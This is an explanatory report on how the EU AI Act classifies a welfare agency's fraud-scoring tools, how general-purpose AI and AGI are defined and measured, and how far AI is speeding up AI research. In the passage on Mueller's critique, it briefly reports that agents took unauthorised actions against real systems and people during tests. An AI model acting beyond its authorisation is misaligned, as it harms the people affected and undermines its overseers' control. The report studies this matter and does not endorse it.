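No rule based on a model's generality or training compute would have covered any of these tools. The EU AI Act has a use-based rule for such cases. Annex III lists uses that make an AI system high-risk, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers (who develop them and put them on the market) and deployers (who use them) must meet extra requirements.

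The European Commission stresses in its draft guidelines that a system in one of the eight areas is high-risk only if it has one of the specific uses on the list. The list is exhaustive, and for essential services it covers deciding on public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and sorting emergency calls. It does not cover tools that only assign benefit applications to caseworkers, or tools that assess claims from companies. Tools for tax relief are also outside the list because the Commission does not count tax relief as a benefit, even though it may be worth as much to a family.

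Human involvement does not take a system off the high-risk list. The Commission reasons that a reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose, and that human oversight can't exempt a system from the high-risk duties because it is one of those duties. California takes the opposite approach and lets a business avoid its rules by having a qualified person review the output. The Dutch case supports the European approach, because the department's staff made every decision themselves and this did not protect people from being selected by a biased model.

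### Duties on provider and deployer

The provider must meet most of its obligations before anyone uses the system. It must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check the training data for errors and bias, and write technical documentation. It must design the system to keep logs and to let people oversee it effectively. The system must also be suitably accurate, and the instructions must state its level of accuracy. Most uses on the list need no outside examiner, so the provider then assesses its own compliance and registers the system in an EU database. Once the system is in use, the provider must monitor it and report serious incidents.

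The deployer must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant. It must tell people that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The welfare agency built its fraud-scoring model for itself, so it has the duties of both provider and deployer.

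Several of these duties address failures in the Dutch case. Anyone properly checking the training data would have asked whether "incorrect" meant that a parent had made a mistake or only that a document was missing. The Act specifically requires providers to look for bias where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happened when the department trained its model on applications the model had selected. Under strict safeguards, providers may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin if they cannot otherwise detect bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, extended that permission to deployers and to AI that is not high-risk.

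The duties would not have applied to the all-or-nothing repayments, which came from the benefits law and the way officials applied it. Even with a perfectly documented model, some families would still have faced those repayment rules, though perhaps not the same families.

The AI Act's duties would not have applied to Robodebt, because matching and averaging by fixed rules is basic data processing, which the Act does not treat as AI. HMRC's comparison of two lists, as publicly described, would probably fall outside the Act for the same reason. Someone in the EU who suffered a similar error would have to rely mainly on data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, whatever technique the computer uses. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender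 relies heavily on it. But a government can authorise automated decisions by law if the law includes suitable safeguards, and Article 22 has no equivalent of the AI Act's checks before a system goes into use.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Annex III would cover a great deal of harmless software if it applied without exceptions. A program that translates benefit applications from Arabic is, on the Commission's reading, part of evaluating those applications. Article 6(3) therefore lets a provider exempt a system that has a listed use but does not materially influence the decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission illustrates with examples:

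- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the year group the child is applying for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a manager's completed promotion report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as benefit decisions that differ from an office's usual practice, and a person properly reviews what it finds.
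- It prepares for an assessment, for example by giving a caseworker references to the relevant law without analysing the case.

The Commission wants these conditions read narrowly. Sorting documents into fixed folders is procedural, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful", or giving them a score or rank, is a judgement that steers the caseworker. In the Commission's examples, a chatbot that helps caseworkers with applications for care or healthcare is exempt if it answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age, but high-risk if it answers legal questions about the applicant's case, even though the caseworker makes the final decision.

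The Commission also exempts AI that summarises medical reports for someone deciding on healthcare benefits, as long as that person reviews the relevant information in the original reports. This is one of its less convincing examples, because a summary saves little time for a caseworker who also reads the reports. The exemption therefore depends on a check that caseworkers have a reason to skip, and a summary that omits a diagnosis can change the outcome.

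A system that profiles people loses the exemption, whichever condition it meets. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age is not necessarily profiling, but using their age to predict their behaviour is. The Commission gives the example of a tool that checks whether recruiters depart from their company's usual hiring pattern. The tool could qualify under the condition on past decisions, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and loses the exemption. In practice, the exemption mostly covers tools that handle documents, because almost any model that scores people profiles them.

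Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in the EU database. National authorities can examine the assessment, order changes and impose fines if a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### Whether the welfare agency's tools are high-risk

The deduplication script is not an AI system under the Act, so it cannot be a high-risk one.

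A version trained on clerks' past decisions would count as AI, so the next question is whether its use is on the list. It probably is, because the tool works on benefit claims and a deletion can stop a payment. It may still qualify for the exemption, because Recital 53 of the Act gives detecting duplicates as an example of a narrow procedural task. In the Commission's version of that example, however, the software marks exact duplicates among the attachments to a visa file and must not filter out or hide anything. A trained model that lists likely duplicates for a clerk to check comes close to this. One that deletes claims by itself, and so ends payments, materially influences the outcome and should not qualify. Profiling isn't an obstacle to the exemption, because checking whether two records belong to the same person does not evaluate that person.

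The agency would also have to consider how the cleaned records are used. When several AI systems work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, the European Commission treats them as one system, to stop providers from splitting a high-risk product into harmless-looking parts. A component can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to outputs that influence the decision. If the fraud-scoring model uses the number of claims per person, each matching error changes somebody's score. The trained deduplication model would then probably be part of a high-risk system, even if a clerk checks its list.

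The fraud-scoring model is much easier to classify. It is AI, and the Commission's draft treats tools that flag benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even if a caseworker then decides whether there was fraud, because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The exemption does not apply because a fraud score evaluates the case and is not a procedural or preparatory step. The model would lose the exemption anyway because it uses personal data to predict how honest someone is, which is profiling. The agency also cannot rely on the Act's exception for detecting financial fraud, because that exception is in the entry on credit scoring and the entry on benefits has no equivalent.

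### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, the agency does not yet have to comply with any of the high-risk duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them through the digital omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

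A system that was on the market or in service before the new date is subject to the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities also have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. The agency can therefore run its current fraud-scoring model for more than three and a half years before it has to comply, unless it redesigns the model after December 2027. A bank's existing credit-scoring model has no final deadline and could stay outside the duties for as long as its design remains the same. The provider may also go on selling copies of it. This gives firms a reason to keep old models unchanged, including models they would otherwise have replaced with fairer ones.

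The omnibus also shortened the public record of exempted systems. The European Commission had proposed to abolish their registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They removed two items from the registration form, including the provider's short explanation of why its system is not high-risk. Anyone can still see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but only the authorities can ask for the reasoning.

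### The burden on simple tools

In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European firms, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. Firms that use simple models complain more specifically that much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a provider needs a risk management process, technical documentation and a quality management system whether its product is a large neural network or a regression with five inputs. Banks and insurers add that financial regulators have supervised their use of such regressions for decades. A small company might reasonably decide that a useful tool isn't worth the paperwork. Public offices would then go back to selecting cases by hunch, which can be just as biased and is harder to audit.

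The European Parliament and Council accepted that the burden was "heavier than expected", but they attributed this to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments rather than to the simplicity of the tools. They gave firms more time and let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, but they did not exempt simple models.

Civil-society organisations reply that a simple tool can harm people as much as a complicated one. They have also long objected to Article 6(3). In September 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, more than a hundred of them called its exemption a dangerous loophole because it would let companies decide whether the rules applied to them. Many of the same groups opposed the omnibus, arguing that each delay leaves people exposed to systems that lawmakers have already recognised as high-risk.

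The industry complaint is strongest for translation, sorting and other clerical software, most of which Article 6(3) already exempts. It is much weaker for models that score people. A regression with five inputs is cheap to document because its entire logic fits on one page. The expensive part of compliance is finding out whether the training labels are accurate and whom the errors affect. The Dutch department needed to know both, and it could not have learned either from the fact that its model was simple. The civil-society groups are right that self-assessment invites abuse, but the ban on exempting systems that profile people prevents the most dangerous abuse, provided that authorities enforce it.

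Neither side's argument addresses Robodebt, where the tool was too simple to count as AI. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a framework would cover both averaging and machine learning. It would also cover far more software, including payroll-style programs that rarely hurt anyone, so it would need an exemption for trivial uses, as Colorado's new law has.

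## How generality is defined and measured

The duties on tools that score benefit claims depend on what officials use the tools for, regardless of how general they are. Applying a rule for general-purpose models, however, requires deciding how general a model is. The EU's legislators described generality in words, and the European Commission later added a figure for training compute. Researchers who want to measure AGI have mostly adapted psychological tests designed for people.

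### The EU definition of a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies whether the developer offers the model as a download, an online service or part of a product. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

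The article also mentions training on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale", which is how the model behind the welfare agency's data agent was trained. The word "including" introduces this as an example, so a model trained another way can still qualify. *Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models* notes that the Act never defines "AI model" itself. Recital 97 does, however, call for a clear separation between general-purpose models and AI systems.

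The terms "wide range" and "competently" are difficult to apply. How many tasks make a wide range depends on what counts as one task. A model that translates between any two of fifty languages performs one task if all translation counts as a single task, but 2,450 if each direction between each pair counts separately. "Competently" is also unclear because the article doesn't specify whether to compare the model with a specialist, an average adult or other software.

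As a rough test, Recital 98 treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale.

### The Commission's figure of 10²³

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train it and it can generate language (including speech and computer code) or turn text into images or video. The Commission rejected a list of tasks that a model must perform. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

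For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the model.

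The Commission chose a threshold of 10²³ FLOP of training compute after looking at eight commercial models with roughly a billion parameters. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, above it. Recital 98's figure of a billion parameters would reverse both results. The Commission prefers compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can easily estimate. The Commission allows those estimates to be off by up to 30%.

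Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that an earlier draft set the threshold at 10²². The Commission raised it because the smallest models on its original list came from universities and non-profit groups, and it did not consider these models typical of those the Act is meant to cover.

Compute alone would be a poor guide to generality, since a developer can use any amount of it to train one narrow skill. The European Commission added the condition about outputs because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission's *General FAQ* stresses that this test is "not an absolute rule". A model that meets both conditions still falls outside the definition if it lacks significant generality, and one that doesn't meet them is covered if it can competently do many different tasks.

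Most of the examples in the guidelines are models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, that are still too narrow to count as general-purpose. A chess program and a model of weather patterns do not meet the condition on outputs. A speech transcription model meets both the compute and output conditions, since it generates text, but the Commission excludes it because it can only transcribe. For the same reason, it excludes models that only read text aloud, make music from lyrics, produce sound effects, or sharpen or repair images.

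These results are sensible, but they do not follow from the figure. In each case, the Commission goes back to asking whether the model "can only competently perform a narrow set of tasks", which restates Article 3(63) and is just as vague.

The vagueness matters less than it might because the resulting duties are fairly light. The provider must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

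### A weather model, protein models and a small chatbot

Suppose a weather service trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP on decades of atmospheric measurements. The model outputs temperature, wind and pressure for each point on a grid, so it fails the condition about outputs, and the Commission's example excludes it. Article 3(63) alone is less decisive, because airlines, farmers and wind-farm operators could all build the model into their software, and someone could describe forecasting storms, frost and wind power as distinct tasks. But these are better described as uses of a single ability, since the model can't do unrelated tasks such as answering a tax question or writing a letter.

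AlphaFold is just as easy to exclude. This Google DeepMind system predicts the three-dimensional positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, is harder to exclude. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters, and the company trained it with about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP by hiding parts of proteins and having the model fill them in. Under a literal reading of Recital 98, this version is general-purpose because it has far more than a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision.

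Under the guidelines, ESM3's classification depends on whether it generates text. It can output a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. But the Commission included text because people use language to communicate and reason, and a string of amino acids is useless for either. ESM3 is therefore best treated as narrow. A narrow model that can design new proteins might still help someone design a toxin, and a rule that applies only to general-purpose models would not cover it.

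A small chatbot can meet the compute criterion for a general-purpose model if it is trained on enough text. If a developer trains a billion parameters on two trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The Commission excludes an example of about this size because the model cannot do many tasks competently. With ten times as much text, the total rises to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which indicates a general-purpose model even if a town council uses the chatbot only to answer questions about rubbish collection.

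The developer could also choose distillation, which means training the small model on the outputs of a much larger one. At this level, the guidelines count only the compute that directly updates the small model's parameters, so they exclude the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled chatbot could summarise, translate and write code well while staying under 10²³. The Commission's exception for capable models below the threshold would cover it, but only if someone tested the chatbot and found these capabilities.

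### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

Few other governments have defined generality as fully as the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines laws, official guidance, strategies and proposals published by 30 July 2026. Its sample includes the EU, the UK, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya, but not the United States or China, because it covers only jurisdictions where no frontier developer has its headquarters.

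Of the 101 documents found to have rules or guidance relevant to general-purpose AI, 59 (58%) contain at least one such provision without defining the class of AI it covers. Definitions are rarer in binding law, where only five of twenty instruments have one. Governments have defined general-purpose AI most often in guidance and strategy papers, where a definition has the least legal effect.

The other 42 documents contain 52 definitions. Schwab and colleagues checked each one for six features, or dimensions:

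- large scale, in parameters or training compute
- ability to perform a variety of tasks
- training on vast amounts of unlabelled data
- use as a foundation for other AI systems
- advanced performance compared with other models of the time
- potential for high impact because of wide use and the risks that come with it

Only the second of these features is generality in the ordinary sense, and just over two thirds of the definitions do not mention it. Training on unlabelled data is the most common feature, appearing in 22 definitions. Eighteen definitions include none of the six features because they define "generative AI" by the kind of content it produces. These definitions would cover the small chatbot and the music generator but not the weather model. They are easy to apply, but they put a model that can only compose songs in the same class as one that can run the welfare agency's whole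 investigation.

The study also distinguishes five ways in which a definition can bring a system into scope:

- **Description:** the system matches a written account of the class, as in Article 3(63).
- **Capability threshold:** the model exceeds a number, such as an amount of training compute.
- **Context of use:** the rule depends on where or how someone uses the model.
- **Designation:** a public authority formally names the system.
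- **Type of output:** the model produces a certain kind of content, such as text or video.

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition, and fifteen of those rely on description, type of output or both. Only the EU and South Korea also use thresholds and designation, and South Korea adds context of use. Developers in most of these jurisdictions therefore have no numerical threshold to check and must judge whether a description fits their product.

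The definitions are also unclear about who must comply. Half describe a model, and only four describe a system in the EU's sense of a product built on a general-purpose model. Many of the rest mix the two or refer only to "AI" or "technology". If a rule with such a definition applied to the data agent, the welfare agency could not easily tell whether the duties fell on it or on the company that trained the model.

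The six dimensions come partly from the AI Act, so, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge, it is unsurprising that the EU is the only jurisdiction whose definitions cover all of them. A law does not always need to define general-purpose AI. A ban on cloning someone's voice to commit fraud works without a definition because the offence is in how the AI is used, but a duty to test general-purpose models before release needs one so that developers know which models to test.

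### Scales for artificial general intelligence

AGI is a higher standard than general-purpose AI and needs a more demanding measure. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposed a scale that grades performance in five steps, from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, to "superhuman", better than everyone. The middle steps correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. The scale separately records whether a system is narrow or general. AlphaFold was superhuman and narrow, while the large multimodal models of the day counted only as "emerging AGI", as the newsletter article *AGI Defined* reported. The paper provided a useful vocabulary but no set of tests for placing a new model on the scale.

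*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, provides tests of generality. It is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed by studying which abilities tend to go together in people's test results. The paper divides intelligence into ten domains worth 10% each, and a total score of 100% means AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
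|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The tests cover abilities common among well-educated people, and many are easy for humans. A superhuman chess program would score close to zero. The tests leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so the score does not directly predict which jobs AI could take over.

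GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, meaning it could not keep what it learned in one conversation for the next. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* compares this to amnesia. Because the ten domains are weighted equally, a system with full marks in the other nine would score 90% even if it retained nothing between conversations. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting hides how much a general intelligence depends on memory.

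*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes to penalise uneven scores across domains, so that strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. The geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten domain scores, each as a fraction of full marks, and takes the tenth root, so a single zero reduces the result to zero. GPT-5 scores 57% on the ordinary average and 0% on the geometric mean. If its memory score rose from zero to one out of ten, the ordinary average would rise to 58% and the geometric mean to about 49%. Legislators who used an AGI score in a law would have to choose between these averages, and no experiment could tell them which one is right.

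In August 2026, the copy of *A Definition of AGI* on the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both long out of date. Google DeepMind has moved away from a single total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile shows what share of people the system outperforms on each faculty. This avoids the weighting problem, but the published profiles are of hypothetical systems, and the paper concludes that existing tests are not good enough to produce reliable profiles of real ones.

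### A benchmark that lasted about six months

Tests of general ability can also become obsolete quickly. The ARC Prize foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure how well AI handles unfamiliar situations. The test puts the AI in small game-like environments without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the AI must explore, build a model of how the environment works, identify a goal and plan a way to reach it.

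In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. ARC-AGI-3 can no longer rank the strongest models, though it still separates them from smaller ones. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

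GPT-6 Astra's September score also depended on the software around the model. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the testers used a connection that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Burnell and colleagues favour testing whole systems, tools included, because that is what people use. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A legal duty based on such a score might apply to a model in one company's product but not in another's.

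OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted Astra's release with "Welcome to the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society observed that neither executive had offered a definition. But ARC Prize said of its own test that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's other results were uneven, with 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The research firm Forrester had published a definition of AGI a year earlier that requires self-learning, collaboration and tool-building. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* judged that Astra met the lowest stage of that definition.

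This disagreement once had contractual consequences for OpenAI, whose earlier agreement with Microsoft included a trigger that depended on AGI. Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when reporters asked whether OpenAI was now formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had that role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Two companies can renegotiate a contract, but if a statute had the same trigger, courts would have to decide what the term meant.

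### Mueller's critique and degrees of generality

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025) that there is no scientific basis for separating AGI from narrow AI, and that belief in such a boundary distracts governments from the digital technology they have to govern. On this view, a system is still software that people built and trained for their purposes, however many tasks it can do.

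Mueller also denies that AI is autonomous in the sense of acting on its own goals, because its objectives come from the people who design, train and instruct it. Many warnings about AGI assume that a sufficiently capable machine would begin to act on such goals.

The events of September 2026 support him on the definition. If experts can look at the same model and scores and disagree about whether it is AGI, the term is unfit to decide who must obey a law. *The wicked nature of AGI* (2025) also starts from the lack of a definition, but asks how to govern AGI as a "wicked problem", a term from planning theory for problems that nobody can state definitively.

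A law can distinguish narrow from general-purpose AI without defining AGI. The model behind the data agent can summarise a court ruling, which AlphaFold cannot do. This is a difference of degree, and laws often set thresholds for such differences. The legal alcohol limit for drivers, for example, is useful because risk rises with alcohol, even though no scientific discovery separates drivers just below the limit from those just above it. Article 3(63) works similarly, since "significant generality" implies that models can be more or less general. Burnell and colleagues likewise treat intelligence as continuous, with many dimensions.

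Generality is harder to compare than blood alcohol because it has several dimensions. A breath test gives one number, so any two drivers can be ranked. If one model is better at memory and another at reasoning, their ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets. Lawmakers can leave that judgement to a regulator or use a proxy such as compute. Either is defensible for a duty to write documentation, where a mistake means some extra paperwork, but a ban or a licence would need a much better measure.

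Mueller's point about autonomy is harder to apply to the agents of 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. These events do not show that the agents had goals of their own, and Mueller could reply that people had given them their tasks. However, an agent can do serious damage while pursuing a task that someone else chose, so knowing where its goals came from is not enough to decide whether it needs special rules. Measuring its generality is not enough either. Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave a system's willingness to take risks out of their ten faculties because it is a tendency rather than an ability, and they recommend testing it separately.

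## What counts as self-improvement

People use "self-improving AI" to mean four things: a model that a company refits on new data, software that tunes a model's settings automatically, AI that speeds up the people who do AI research, and AI that carries out the whole research cycle without them. The first two are ordinary features of data-analysis products. Concerns about runaway progress focus on AI that does AI research, because each better model could help produce the next one sooner. By late 2026, AI was speeding up researchers at the leading developers, but people still directed the work.

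### Refitting and automated tuning

Suppose the welfare agency refits its fraud-scoring model every month. Investigators close a few thousand more cases, analysts add the results to the training data, and a computer recalculates the weights. The scores may become more accurate because the model now reflects recent kinds of fraud, but the equation, the inputs and the training method stay the same. The gains also shrink as data accumulates. Random error in an estimate from n examples typically falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Refitting can also make a model worse. This may have happened in the Dutch benefits department, which trained its model on applications that the same model had selected.

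Automated tuning replaces some of the analyst's work. Before training, someone has to choose which inputs to include, how strongly to penalise large weights, and whether to use a regression or another kind of model. Products sold as "AutoML" (automated machine learning) try hundreds of combinations, check each one on claims kept out of the training data, and keep the best. They search only the options people have listed and rank them only by the measure of success people have chosen. If the software compares 500 versions on the same claims, the best version's lead is probably partly luck, so a careful analyst tests it again on new claims.

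Neither process gets better at producing improvements. A better fraud-scoring model doesn't help anyone build its replacement, and the tuning software is no better at tuning after a thousand searches than it was before the first.

### From research assistant to researcher

AI research is different because the systems it produces can help do the research. Researchers choose a question, design an experiment, write the code, run it on expensive chips, interpret the result and decide what to try next. They then use the ideas that work in the next large training run.

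General-purpose models that can write and run programs now do much of the work in the middle of this cycle. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up or release a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

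The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a much stricter standard. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. OpenAI's intern is far from that standard, but there is no obvious point between them at which assistance becomes automation.

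### The arithmetic of partial automation

A simple formula, known in computer science as Amdahl's law, gives the effect of speeding up part of a job. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If a research project needs 100 days of work and AI does 80 days' worth of it ten times faster, that part takes 8 days. The other 20 days are unchanged, so the project takes 28 days and the overall speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6 times. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, a speed-up of 5 times.

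Now suppose that cleaning data takes 10 of the 100 days and a tool eliminates that work. The project then takes 90 days, a speed-up of about 1.1. A data-cleaning tool can therefore contribute to AI research, and some already do. Developers of language models routinely remove duplicate pages from their training text, using software similar to the agency's deduplication script. A law against software that "contributes to AI development" would cover that script as well as the most capable agents.

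The difference is one of degree, but it is large. If AI does a fraction p of the work, the highest possible speed-up is 1/(1 − p), which is about 1.1 when AI does 10% of the work, 5 at 80% and 100 at 99%. At 100% the formula sets no limit. Automating the last fifth of the work therefore matters much more than automating any earlier fifth, and the last fifth probably includes deciding which experiments are worth doing.

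The formula treats research as a fixed list of tasks, but researchers change the list. One Anthropic employee quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explained that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI, they try many more. The formula also leaves out the computing power that experiments need and the tendency of good ideas to get harder to find.

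Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to include both of these. The essay asks how much faster researchers must work for a developer's models to improve twice as fast. Some improvement comes from larger training runs, which the researchers' extra speed does not enlarge, so progress in software has to more than double. If software used to supply between half and two-thirds of all progress, it must now advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments, and in Cotra's simple model

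software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same amount of computing, doubling software progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. The true figure could plausibly be much higher or lower, since it depends on assumptions that nobody has measured well.

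Amdahl's law also describes a single speed-up, whereas runaway progress would need repeated ones. Suppose one generation of models takes twelve months to develop and each generation doubles the speed of research. The following generations take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and any number of them would fit into two years. But if each generation is also twice as hard to develop as the last, every one takes twelve months and progress doesn't accelerate. Much of the disagreement about recursive self-improvement is about whether research would speed up faster than it gets harder.

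### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, but did not try the unreleased models.

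METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. METR dated each model by when most employees got access to it, so that it could include models that Anthropic never released. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

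That interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. When METR varied its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it was. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models don't fit this alternative explanation.

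METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had mattered in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the largest of these. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

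Work can become twelve times faster while progress only doubles, for at least two reasons. In the simple formula, speeding up 55% of the work twelvefold doubles the overall pace, because the tasks that people still do limit it. In Cotra's model, AI speeds up all of the researchers' labour about tenfold, but the supply of computing limits progress. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a better model could take over the remaining human tasks, but if computing is the limit, the company needs more chips.

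*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted the details. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR did say that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". One of these researchers, quoted in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI, said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute still were.

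The study describes AI that speeds up human researchers but does not run the whole cycle. The size of the effect remains quite uncertain, and outsiders cannot check some of the evidence.

### Time horizons and the limits of judgement

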